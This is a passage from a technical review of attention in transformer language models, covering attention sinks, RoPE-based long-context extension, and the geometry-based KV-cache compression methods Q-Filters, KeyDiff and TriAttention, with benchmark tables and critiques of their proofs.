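| 1/2 (RoPE-ID) | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
| 3/4 | 33.2 | 27.4 | 21.6 |
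| 7/8 | 34.2 | 16.1 | 9.1 |

A quarter was better than half at every length. With an eighth, the model did best on short texts but collapsed at 16,000 tokens. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that a model with too few fast pairs learns to infer position from gradual drift in its vectors, which doesn't carry over to longer texts. They chose one half to leave a safety margin.

Slowing the slowest pair from two turns over the training length to one lowered the score at 16,000 tokens from 30.8 to 16.1. Leaving out the temperature scaling halved the score at that length, but the exact strength of the scaling made little difference.

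The researchers also trained the smaller models further on texts of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the YaRN model scored 12.3 on RULER, the RoPE-ID model 19.8, and a model using both methods 29.2. The combined model scored highest at every length from 4,000 tokens up. If both methods fixed the same problem, combining them should have added little, so long texts probably cause more than one problem.

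### Does the lost sink cause the failure?

Losing the sink is enough to ruin a model's predictions, as Xiao and colleagues saw when they dropped the opening tokens from a cache of only 1,024. But on long texts, something else may ruin the predictions before the loss of the sink matters.

Models that don't need an attention sink provide some indirect evidence. A gate is a learned factor that scales a head's output, so the head can be turned off without directing its attention to the first token. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) compares models on RULER at up to 32,000 tokens and then, with YaRN, at longer lengths. The standard model gave nearly half of its attention to the first token, and its score fell from 79.5 at 32,000 tokens to 37.5 at 64,000. A model with gates and sparse attention gave the first token under 4%, and its score fell only from 82.3 to 69.5. Sparse attention without gates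 did little better than the standard model, so the gates account for most of the difference.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The paper suggests that ordinary models use sinks to regulate their attention weights and that the sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the rotations. This explanation fits Wertheimer and colleagues' claim that dependence on a sink makes models fragile. But gates also change what a head can compute, and the gated models still lost accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sink.

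Several RoPE-ID results point to other causes. In the 1-billion-parameter RoPE-ID model, the clouds stayed stable and separate on long texts, but the RULER score still fell from 39.2 to 14.3 without temperature scaling. The softmax divides attention among more keys on a longer text, and *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents another extension method, treats this as a separate failure from unfamiliar rotation angles.

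Models without rotation also fail on long inputs. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) tested several position encodings on models trained on 2,048 tokens. At 3,072 tokens, the models with RoPE no longer found any planted facts. Models with no position encoding found 2.5% on average at that length and none at 4,096 tokens. In one standard model examined layer by layer, attention spread almost evenly over the text and no longer focused on the planted fact in any layer. RoPE can't be the only reason for such failures, though models without position encoding may fail for different reasons.

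If RoPE does lower the sink's weight, overlap between the clouds may be only part of the reason. The previous section found that sink keys usually point partly towards the queries, and rotation can undo that alignment too. The sink is at the start of the text, so it is the most distant key for every query. Suppose the sink's logit is 4.4 at short distances and all of it comes from pair 45 in Llama 3. That pair turns by 46 degrees over 8,192 tokens, which lowers the logit to 3.0, and by about 185 degrees over 32,768 tokens, which lowers it to −4.4. The sink would then lose its weight even if the ordinary keys' logits stayed the same. Wertheimer and colleagues do not report how the sink's own logit changes with distance, so their data can't separate the two effects.

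None of these published experiments restores only the sink. PI (position interpolation, which slows all pairs equally), YaRN and RoPE-ID also change the rotation of ordinary keys. A direct test would leave all rotations unchanged and add a constant to the sink's logit on long texts, just large enough to restore its weight to the level seen in training. If RULER scores recovered, Wertheimer and colleagues would be right about the cause. It would also help to measure the sink in the model that rotates half its channels, which scored almost zero at 8,000 tokens even though half of its channels still kept the clouds apart. If its sink still worked at that length, the sink could not be the explanation.

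Some evidence also suggests that long texts do not inherently require sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models with a loss that counted only predictions late in the text, most sinks disappeared. A model that has learned to depend on a sink may still fail when the sink stops working.

### A rival account: unstable preferences between keys

Another line of work explains long-context failures without sinks. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) argues that unfamiliar angles are not a sufficient explanation, because a model can keep a low perplexity on long texts and still be unable to retrieve information from them. It shows instead that rotation weakens a head's preference for keys that resemble the query. If the components of the vectors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, a similar key's average advantage over a random one at distance $\Delta$ is

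$$2\sigma^2 \sum_f \cos(\omega_f \Delta)$$

With Llama 3's rotation speeds, the sum is 64 at distance zero, about 17 at 8,192 tokens and about 7 at 65,536. Most of the drop happens within the training length, and the sum continues to decline smoothly beyond it.

In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove that as texts grow, the chance that a change of position reverses a head's preference between two keys approaches one half. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) extend this theory to vectors from trained models, which use some rotation speeds much more than others.

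For example, suppose a query's logit for key A exceeds its logit for key B by $1 + 2\cos m$ when both keys are $m$ tokens away. The 1 comes from slowly rotating pairs of dimensions and the cosine term from a fast one. A's logit is higher by 3 at distance zero, but B's is higher whenever $\cos m$ is below −0.5, which happens at about a third of all distances. Removing the fast pair would make the ordering stable, but moving a key by one token would then barely change its logit, so the head couldn't distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys must have at least one of these problems beyond a certain text length.

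The researchers then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which problem seemed worse for each task. Accuracy improved in 63% of 49 task settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama, by up to 25 points. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers tried several strengths for each setting and picked the best one using the same examples on which they reported accuracy, so some of the gains would have appeared by chance.

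The two accounts differ in what a working sink could fix. Raising the sink's weight reduces every other key's weight by the same factor, so the ranking of those keys stays the same. If a head gives the wrong key more weight than the right one, restoring the sink could at most reduce the damage. It could not make the head retrieve the right key.

The two explanations also predict different patterns of decline. The standard model in *Gated Sparse Attention* lost 9 points on RULER between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, before the paper extended it with YaRN. A gradual weakening of preferences between keys readily explains this decline, but loss of the sink does not, because in Llama 3 the sink's weight stayed high within the training length. Wertheimer and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model declined much more suddenly, with its score falling from 46.2 to 0.1 when the text doubled from 4,096 to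 8,192 tokens. Over that doubling, only three or four more of its 64 pairs complete a full turn, too few to make most preferences between keys unstable at once. The collapse is easier to explain if the model had learned to rely on something that holds only within its training length, such as a working sink or a pair that never changes sign.

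## Predicting attention from the geometry alone

Software can save memory by discarding part of the KV cache, but it has to choose which keys to discard before later queries exist. Some methods choose using only the keys' locations in vector space. If a head's queries share a direction, a key's location should predict how much attention it will receive, and these methods test that prediction.

### The average logit of a key

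As described earlier, Godey and colleagues found that a head's mean query is approximately $\kappa u$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $\kappa$ a positive number. For a fixed key, averaging the dot product over all queries gives the key's dot product with the mean query. The key's average logit is therefore

$$\bar s(k)\approx\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,(u\cdot k)$$

Q-Filters, the compression method built on this result, stores $u$ for every head and discards the keys with the lowest $u \cdot k$.

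The formula is almost true by definition, because it holds in any head where $u$ points exactly along the mean query, however tightly the queries cluster. It predicts attention only if keys with high average logits also receive most of the attention. They might not if individual queries differ a lot from the average. RoPE could also give a key high logits at some distances and low logits at others, whereas Q-Filters gives each key a single score.

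### Why short keys often receive more attention

A key's projection on $u$ is its length times the cosine of the angle between them. If that cosine is about the same for all keys in a head and equals $-c$, the average logit becomes

$$\bar s(k)\approx-\frac{\kappa c}{\sqrt d}\,\|k\|$$

so shorter keys have higher logits. For example, take a head with 128 dimensions, a mean query of length 9 and a cosine of −0.2. A key of length 5 has an average logit of −0.8, and one of length 20 has −3.2. The short key gets about 11 times the weight of the long one. With a cosine of +0.2 the signs flip, and the long key gets 11 times the weight of the short one.

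Researchers knew of this pattern before they had this explanation. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, noticed that tokens with high attention in Llama 2 7B, such as the start-of-text marker and the full stop, had unusually short keys. They compressed the cache by keeping only the shortest keys. On Wikipedia text, removing half the cache did not raise perplexity for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B or Gemma. A version of Llama 2 7B for long texts found a planted sentence 99% of the time with half the cache, and a planted passkey every time with a tenth of it. The link between key length and attention was weak around layer 12 and in the first two layers, which the method leaves uncompressed by default.

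Keeping the longest keys reduced accuracy on these retrieval tests to zero or nearly zero, which was worse than keeping random keys. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because sink keys tend to be short. A cache of only long keys therefore usually lacks the sink, and losing the sink can by itself ruin a model's predictions. A fairer control would always keep the sink and apply the two rules to the remaining keys.

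### How well Q-Filters works

Godey and colleagues compared each key's projection on $u$ and its length with the average attention the key received from later queries in Llama 3.2 1B. In most heads, the projection matched the ranking of keys by attention noticeably better than length did. The formula predicts this, because length ignores direction.

The projection also worked well for compression. When Llama 3.1 8B kept one key in 32, it still found 99% of planted sentences in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and it found 91% with one key in 64. When the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 predicted long texts with a cache of only 512 tokens, Q-Filters had the lowest perplexity of the compression methods tested. Its increase in perplexity was up to 65% smaller than the increase from keeping the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

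The RULER results for Llama 3.1 70B show more of the method's limits. These tests used texts of 4,096 tokens and an eighth of the cache. SnapKV, the second method in the table, ranks keys by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt.

| Keys kept | One planted fact | Fact among similar ones | Question answering | Tracing variables | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Filters | 71.1 | 22.9 | 37.6 | 100 | 56.1 |
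| SnapKV | 68.7 | 15.1 | 42.8 | 83.2 | 50.5 |
| First and latest tokens | 15.7 | 14.1 | 62.3 | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| Shortest keys | 55.9 | 8.7 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

Q-Filters did best overall, so it must identify useful keys beyond the sink. The key-length rule did no better on average than keeping the first and latest tokens.

A model needs only one brief calibration. Calculating the directions for the 70-billion-parameter model took less than three minutes on two graphics processors. Texts in different domains and languages produced very similar directions, which supports the earlier evidence that the mean query depends more on the model than on the text.

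### Keys that differ from the mean key

Park and colleagues predict attention without using queries. Their method, KeyDiff, scores each key by its cosine similarity to the mean key and keeps the least similar keys. In Llama 3.2 3B, they measured the rank correlation between a key's dissimilarity to the mean and the attention it receives. This correlation is 1 if both put the keys in the same order. It averaged 0.94 over the 24 layers they list (the model has 28) and ranged from about 0.90 to 0.97.

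This correlation is surprisingly high for a score that contains no information about the queries. If the mean key points away from the mean query, a key that differs from the mean key may point less directly away from the query. But in 128 dimensions, the key could differ in a direction unrelated to the queries. The correlation suggests that keys differ largely along directions that affect their dot product with the mean query.

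However, a rank correlation counts all keys equally, and most keys receive almost no attention. A score could order thousands of unimportant keys correctly, misplace the ten that determine the output, and still reach 0.94. LongBench better tests whether KeyDiff finds the keys that matter. The losses were small at limits of 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, but a limit of 2,048 is more demanding because it keeps only about 31% of a prompt on average. TOVA, another method in the comparison, keeps the keys that the latest query attends to most.

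| How Llama 3.1 8B read the prompt | Full cache | KeyDiff | SnapKV | TOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In blocks of 128 tokens | 49.2 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| All at once | 50.7 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |

The two rows cover slightly different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a row are exact. When the model processed the prompt in blocks, it had to discard keys before processing the rest. In that setting, KeyDiff clearly outperformed the attention-based methods, especially in a passage-retrieval test, where it scored 96.0 and SnapKV scored 51.5. The advantage disappeared when the model processed the whole prompt before discarding any keys. A key's position is therefore a useful substitute for future attention, but it was no better than attention weights from the whole prompt.

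### How little KeyDiff's two bounds guarantee

Park and colleagues support KeyDiff with two inequalities. The first, given earlier, limits how far a key with attention weight $w$ can point away from the query. If all squared key lengths are below $M$ and there are very many keys, the cosine between the key and the query must be at least $\frac{-\ln(1-w)}{2M}-1$. With fewer keys, this minimum is slightly lower.

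The inequality assumes a query of length 1 and leaves out the division by $\sqrt d$, so applying it to a real head requires multiplying the key's length by the query's length and dividing by $\sqrt d$. With queries and keys of length 20 in 128 dimensions, the effective key length is 400/√128, or about 35, and $M$ is 1,250. Even a key with 99% of the attention then only needs a cosine above −0.998, so it could point almost directly away from the query.

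The limit is so low partly because it doesn't account for the number of keys. A large weight is harder to reach when there are more keys, but the terms in $\ln n$ cancel in the proof. Keeping them raises the limit for a key of full length to −0.67 with 999 other keys, so the key can still point away from the query.

The inequality can also be false for short keys. One step in the proof replaces the key's length with the maximum allowed, which is valid only if the key's cosine with the query is positive. Suppose 100 keys of length 9.9 and one key of length 0.01 all point directly away from a query of length 1. The short key has a logit of −0.01 and the others −9.9, so the short key gets 99.5% of the attention. With $M = 100$, the inequality requires its cosine to be at least −0.97, but the actual cosine is −1. Sink keys tend to be short, so the proof can fail for the keys that matter most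 to the argument.

The second inequality, also mentioned earlier, concerns a key that points toward the query and an average key that points away from it. If their cosines with the query are $\beta$ and $\alpha$, their cosine with each other is at most

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta-\alpha)^2$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.2. In the earlier example of a 128-dimensional cloud, an ordinary key has a cosine of about 0.85 with the mean key. The upper limit on a key's cosine with the mean key falls below 0.85 only if $\beta$, the key's cosine with the query, exceeds 0.35. A key with a $\beta$ of 0.2 could still have a cosine of up to 0.92 with the mean key, so KeyDiff might discard it before an ordinary key.

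This inequality is valid, but KeyDiff needs the converse, that keys unlike the mean key point toward the queries. The inequality doesn't show this, because many of those keys could be at right angles to both the mean key and the queries. The evidence for KeyDiff is therefore the measured correlation and the benchmarks.

### A curve in token distance

Q-Filters and KeyDiff give each key one score, whatever its distance from the query. *TriAttention* adds distance. With RoPE, the logit of a query and a key $\Delta$ tokens apart is a sum of cosines, one for each pair of channels, as shown earlier. Each term is linear in the query and in the key. If the variation in the queries is unrelated to the variation in the keys at that distance, averaging over both therefore just replaces the vectors with their means:

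$$\hat s(\Delta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_f\|\mu_{q,f}\|\,\|\mu_{k,f}\|\cos(\omega_f\Delta+\phi_f)$$

Here $\phi_f$ is the angle between the two means in pair $f$ before rotation. The model's design fixes the speeds, and training determines the amplitudes and angles. A head can therefore attend more strongly at certain distances even if all its queries are identical and all its keys are identical.

Take a head with two active pairs. In the fast pair, the means point the same way, with an amplitude of 1 and a speed of 1 radian per token. In the slow pair, they point in opposite directions, with an amplitude of 3 and a speed of 0.01.

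| Distance | Fast pair | Slow pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −3.00 | −2.46 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −3.00 | −3.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −2.99 | −2.03 |
| 157 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 314 | 0.99 | 3.00 | 3.99 |

This head favors keys about 300 tokens back. The fast pair adds a ripple that repeats every six tokens or so.

To test the formula, the researchers calculated the curve for each of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B from sample text and compared it with real logits on a sequence of about 10,000 tokens. For each query, they took the logits at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, calculated their correlation with the curve, and averaged the results over all queries. Averaged over heads, the correlation was above 0.5 in each of three models, based on Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. For the example head, the first in the first layer, the correlation was 0.72.

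That head has a higher correlation than most. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was above 0.5 in 53.5% of heads, above 0.7 in 13.0% and above 0.9 in 0.8%. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for after the best possible rescaling, which is about half in the example head and about a quarter in a head with a correlation of 0.5.

The curve fits only moderately well even though most of the heads have very tight clouds. The correlation depends on how much the curve changes with distance, which can be small even when the mean is long enough to make the cloud tight. If most of the product of the means lies in slow pairs, the curve is almost flat over 10,000 tokens. The logits then differ mainly because individual queries and keys differ from their means, even if only slightly.

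Correlation also ignores the size of the predicted variation. A curve that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 can correlate perfectly with logits that range from −5 to 5, but softmax turns the two into very different attention weights.

### TriAttention as a compression method

For compression, TriAttention replaces the mean key with the actual key and keeps the mean query. It scores each key at 17 distances, from 1 to 65,536 tokens ahead, and averages the scores. It then adds a term that grows with the key's length and has more weight in channel pairs where the queries are less concentrated.

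The next table shows the percentage of AIME problems that Qwen3-8B solved with a cache of 2,048 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. R-KV ranks keys by recent attention and removes redundant ones.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 57.1 | 40.8 |
| TriAttention | 42.1 | 32.9 |
| SnapKV | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| R-KV | 25.4 | 17.5 |

With 4,096 tokens, TriAttention scored 54.6 and 43.3. The second score is higher than the full cache's 40.8, but by less than one problem.

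Removing the score based on the mean query lowered accuracy on the 2025 exam from 32.9% to 21.2%. The paper treats this drop as evidence for distance preferences, but the removed score also contained the information that Q-Filters uses, the position of each key relative to the mean query. A test that changed only the future distances provides better evidence. On the 2024 exam, accuracy was 28.7% with 17 evenly spaced distances and 45.8% when each distance was twice the one before, so the choice of distances clearly matters to the score.

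### Should a method keep short keys or discard them?

The key-length rule keeps short keys, whereas TriAttention's length term favors long ones. The paper illustrates why with a head that favors distant keys but gives little attention to the first token, the most distant of all, because its key is short. Other methods also favor long keys, including a rule that Yadla tested in Mistral 7B in *Norm-Guided KV-Cache Eviction for Memory-Efficient Reasoning*, which keeps long keys along with recent ones. With a cache of 256 tokens, the model solved 5% of a set of school mathematics problems under this rule, against 25% when it kept only the most recent tokens.

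The sign of the average logit explains much of the conflict. As with sink keys, shortening a key moves its logit toward zero, so the key gains attention if the logit was negative and loses attention if it was positive. A longer key therefore gets more attention from a query only if the cosine between them is positive. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) incorrectly states that this happens for any query not at right angles to the key.

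In a model with RoPE, the sign of the average logit can depend on the distance between query and key. In the example with two pairs, the average logit is negative at a distance of 3 and positive at 314, so in the same head, short keys get higher logits near the query and long keys get higher logits far from it. TriAttention's illustration shows a head that prefers distant keys, which fits this explanation if the preference comes from positive logits.

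How much the queries vary also matters. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, model the queries as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_q$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix describes how far the queries spread in each direction. Before softmax divides by the total, the key's expected weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt d}\big]=\exp\left(\frac{\mu_q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}+\frac{k^{\top}\Sigma k}{2d}\right)$$

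The first term is the average logit from Q-Filters. The second is never negative and grows with the square of the key's length. Longer keys have more variable logits, and because softmax is exponential, a logit above the average adds more weight than one equally far below it removes. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) similarly concludes that keys along directions in which queries vary a lot receive more attention on average.

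The next table gives the exponent for a head with 128 dimensions, a mean query of length 9, and keys that have a cosine of −0.2 with the mean query.

| Standard deviation of queries per channel | Key of length 10 | Key of length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The short key gets more attention in the tight cloud, but the long key gets more in the loose cloud, although the average logits are unchanged. Similarly, TriAttention's length term matters most where the queries are least concentrated.

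The choice of model may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B lost little accuracy on five LongBench tasks when it kept only the shortest half of its keys, according to Devoto and colleagues. In *TriAttention*, the same rule lowered Qwen3-8B's average over 16 LongBench tasks from 47.2 to 35.1. Qwen3 uses QK normalisation, which controls the length of each key, so length may carry less information in that model. But the rule also did badly on RULER with Llama 3.1 70B, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation.

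Park and colleagues argue that key length has little effect because most keys are about equally long. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* found that key lengths vary widely within the layers of Qwen2.5 7B, but it pooled all the heads in each layer. Softmax compares only keys within the same head, and the pooled figures don't show how much the lengths of keys within a head differ.

The two rules probably disagree mainly because of the sign of the average logit, with distance and the spread of the queries determining when each rule works. Researchers could test this by measuring how key length relates to attention at distances where a head's average logit is positive, and separately at distances where it is negative. None of these papers reports that comparison.

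### What the scores leave out

Writing each query and key as a mean plus a residual splits the logit into four parts, as before. With rotation, the parts that involve the mean key no longer cancel.

| Part | What it captures | Scores that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean query and mean key | Distances that the head prefers on average | TriAttention |
| Mean query and key residual | Keys that attract queries in general | Q-Filters, TriAttention and, indirectly, KeyDiff |
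| Query residual and mean key | Distances that one query prefers | None |
| Query residual and key residual | A match between one query and one key | None |

Expected Attention uses the typical size of the query residuals, but no method can compute the residual of a query that does not exist yet. A head that looks up a name or a number relies on that individual residual.

A score's high correlation with average attention is weak evidence that it predicts query-specific lookups. Averaging over many queries cancels the query residuals in the logits, so a score can predict the average well even if every query attends to a different key. Godey and colleagues' comparison has this limitation.

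*TriAttention*'s correlations avoid it because they compare the curve with individual queries. The curve captures a quarter of the variation in a typical head, but the other three quarters are not necessarily content matching. Some of that variation comes from keys that attract all queries, which Q-Filters can predict. The test also samples at most 14 distances per query on a text of 10,000 tokens. If a query puts most of its attention on one matching key, that key will rarely be at a sampled distance, so it will hardly affect the correlation.

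Retrieval tests give more direct evidence. A single planted sentence is often unusual in its surroundings, so its keys may stand out before anyone asks about it. When the text contains several similar facts and the question concerns only one, nothing distinguishes the right one until the question is known. On RULER, switching from a single planted sentence to several similar facts lowered Q-Filters' score from 71.1 to 22.9. Park and colleagues saw a similar weakness in KeyDiff when a model had to find one person's number in a phone book. It worked well with short phone books, but its accuracy fell as they grew longer.

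Long reasoning also requires a model to return to particular earlier tokens. *TriAttention* tested this by having Qwen3-8B simulate a network search that required remembering its path and backtracking. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the method performed about as well as the full cache up to a depth of 16 and began to do worse beyond 18. R-KV's accuracy dropped from about 61% at a depth of 14 to 31% at 16. A score computed without future queries can therefore preserve much specific information, at least until the cache is too small to hold everything the model may need.

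Including the spread of the queries seems to help retrieval. On RULER texts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B with half its cache scored 66.1 with TriAttention and 94.7 with Expected Attention. The two scores come from different papers, but SnapKV scored 55.6 in one and 55.7 in the other, so the tests were probably very similar. Expected Attention also uses the length of the value vectors and lets some heads keep more keys than others, which may account for part of its lead.

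Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the whole cache and choosing keys only once the query is known. On seven difficult RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.3 when it read 1% of the cache at each step, including averages that stood in for the unread keys, and 87.0 with full attention. Each query therefore needs few individual keys, but different queries can need different ones. The method finds these keys by projecting queries and keys onto the 32 directions along which the queries have the most squared length. In a separate test that read one key in 32, this found 94% of the 32 keys with the highest logits. A head therefore seems to match individual queries with keys mostly along a few dozen directions, far more than the one that Q-Filters uses.

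## How the geometry forms in training and what alters it

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) proposed in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that queries and keys drift away from the origin during training. They wanted to know why the vectors inside transformers tend to point in similar directions. They found this tendency even in models that read single characters or bytes, and in many speech and image models. The usual explanation, that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction, did not seem to account for these cases, so they looked for a cause in attention itself.

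### Drift along a shared line

Godey and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of BERT language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They ran 128 text samples through the checkpoints and calculated each head's mean query and mean key.

In almost all heads, the mean query and mean key came to lie close to a single line through the origin. They drifted in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers, where their cosine became negative. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each head has 64 dimensions, where the cosine of two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.125. The timing differed between heads. In one head, the means began drifting in the same direction within the first few steps, while in another they began drifting in opposite directions only after 8% of training. Models trained from other random seeds behaved similarly.

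Attention became sharper over the same period, with more of each query's weight on a few tokens. The early layers remained sharper than the last ones, even though their queries and keys drifted in the same direction. Sharp attention therefore doesn't require queries and keys to lie on opposite sides of the origin.

### Why drift can sharpen attention

An earlier version of the study, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), proposed that drifting input vectors make attention sharper. To test this without training, Godey and colleagues built a transformer block with BERT's random starting weights and fed it 16 sequences of 512 random token vectors. They added the same vector to every token and gradually increased that vector's length. As it grew, the logits moved away from zero, upward for some starting weights and downward for others. The largest attention weights rose and the smallest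 fell, although a short added vector had little effect.

Godey and colleagues explain this by the growing dot product between the mean query and the mean key. BERT has no RoPE, so this product cancels in softmax and can't be the whole explanation. A longer mean query matters because it magnifies the differences between keys.

For example, a head might have 64 dimensions and 512 keys that vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 per channel. If every query equals a mean query of length 2, the logits have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the strongest key gets about 0.3% of the weight, slightly more than an even share of 0.2%. If the mean query has length 20, the standard deviation of the logits is 1.25 and the strongest key gets about 4%.

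This calculation does not involve the mean key. A benefit from sharper attention could explain why queries drift, but not why keys also drift or in which direction. Godey and colleagues also consider the reverse order, in which training favors sharp attention and this causes the drift. They acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation.

Two studies of training dynamics suggest why some heads start late. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses training from very small starting weights. In its theory, the query and key matrices stay small at first and then collapse toward low rank. A rank-one matrix maps every input onto a single line through the origin. If the inputs also share a large common component, most of the mapped vectors fall on the same side of the origin, which would produce a cloud with one dominant direction.

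*Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes a training run in which the query and key matrices condensed into a few directions. Between steps 350 and 550, all queries attended increasingly to the first token. Later, the other tokens attended to it less, so a pattern that resembles a sink can appear early in training and then fade.

### More query dimensions, fewer key dimensions

*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports a different measurement that seems at first to contradict the idea of tight query clouds. The researchers trained 36 small GPT-like models on Wikipedia text, one character at a time. The models had four, six or eight layers, and each layer had four heads of 64 dimensions. The query and key matrices started out independent, identical, or with their nonzero entries in different columns.

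Gupta and colleagues measured how many dimensions the queries and keys of each layer occupied, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes. The ratio is 1 if the vectors vary along only one axis, and equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally along all of them. The researchers joined the heads of each layer before calculating the ratio and averaged the results over four random seeds. Over 45 passes through the data, the queries' ratio grew in 49 of 54 layer histories, the keys' ratio shrank in 50, and the gap between the two widened in all 54.

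Whether this agrees with tight clouds depends on whether the calculation subtracts the mean. Computing a covariance matrix normally does, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. In the earlier example of a 128-dimensional cloud with a mean of length 9, the participation ratio is 128 with the mean subtracted and 1.9 without. The queries' ratio averaged 10.5 in the middle layers of the small models. If the mean wasn't subtracted, no direction could hold more than 31% of the squared length, compared with over 75% on average in Llama 3.

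When the mean is subtracted, the participation ratio describes only how the vectors vary around it, and even a tight cloud can vary along many dimensions. A growing participation ratio for the queries is therefore compatible with the mean resultant lengths near 1 in *TriAttention*. A shrinking ratio for the keys means that they differ from one another along fewer directions, but their cloud may not be getting tighter.

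Gupta and colleagues then intervened in the training of eight-layer models. In one experiment, they repeatedly shrank all but the 32 largest singular values of the key matrix, which forced the keys into fewer directions. In another, they repeatedly restored the key matrix's original singular values. They also froze the key matrix or the query matrix. The next table shows averages over five seeds. The third column expresses entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, as the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attention equally.

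| Intervention | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | Standard deviation of logits | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 8.9 | 4.43 | 1.207 |
| Keys forced into fewer directions | 2.08 | 8.0 | 5.41 | 1.227 |
| Key singular values restored | 2.29 | 9.9 | 3.59 | 1.216 |
| Key matrix frozen | 2.60 | 13.5 | 3.21 | 1.217 |
| Query matrix frozen | 2.55 | 12.8 | 3.59 | 1.220 |

Forcing the keys into fewer directions made attention slightly sharper, and freezing the key matrix made it softer. The change in dimension may not be the reason. After shrinking the smaller singular values, the researchers rescaled the matrix, which would enlarge the remaining directions and spread the logits further apart. Freezing the queries also softened attention almost as much as freezing the keys. The experiments show that changing the key matrix affects attention, but the researchers did not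 examine the position of the key cloud.

The trend may be limited to early training. Among six series of public checkpoints from larger models, the gap between query and key dimensions grew over training only in Pythia-70M. In GPT-2 small, the gap rose sharply during the first few percent of training and then declined.

### Larger heads have more sinks

If a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from the other keys, smaller heads should have fewer sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with heads of different sizes. In the first series, every layer had 32 heads, whatever their size. In the second, the number of heads fell as their size rose, which kept the total at 4,096 head dimensions per layer. The table shows the share of heads with a sink, using Gu and colleagues' measure.

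| Dimensions per head | 32 heads per layer | 4,096 dimensions per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 256 | not tested | 52.1% |

The second series is the better test, because in the first, smaller heads also reduce the layer's total capacity. Even so, the models with small heads predicted text slightly worse, with a perplexity of 10.7 at 8 dimensions per head and 10.1 at 128. This difference matters because sinks also depend on how well training goes. With a quarter of the usual learning rate, only 18.6% of heads had a sink. Doubling the training data raised the share from 46.0% to 63.3%. Gu and colleagues likewise found that sinks appear only after effective optimisation on enough data.

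In principle, one dimension would be enough to keep the sink key apart, but that is an eighth of a small head's capacity and less than 1% of a 128-dimensional head's. The share of capacity a sink takes up may therefore matter more than whether there is room for it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured sinks, not the shape of the clouds.

### Gates and learned sinks

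Two changes to attention let a head rest without using the first token. The first is the kind of gate described earlier. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, point out that an ordinary sink already works much like one. If the sink's value vector is zero and it receives a share $a_s$ of the attention, the output is

$$o = (1-a_s)\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde a_j v_j$$

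where the weights $\tilde a_j$ are the other tokens' shares, rescaled to add up to 1. A sink with 75% of the attention thus has the same effect as a gate set to 0.25.

The second change is a learned sink, a trainable number $b$ for each head that the model adds to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

This works like an extra key with a logit of $b$ and a value of zero. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses it. It lets a head give ordinary keys little weight without needing low dot products for them. In the earlier example with 999 ordinary keys, a learned sink takes the same 75% of the weight whether the keys have logits of −8 and $b$ is 0, or the keys have logits of 0 and $b$ is 8. The model can create the gap by raising $b$ alone, without moving the clouds.

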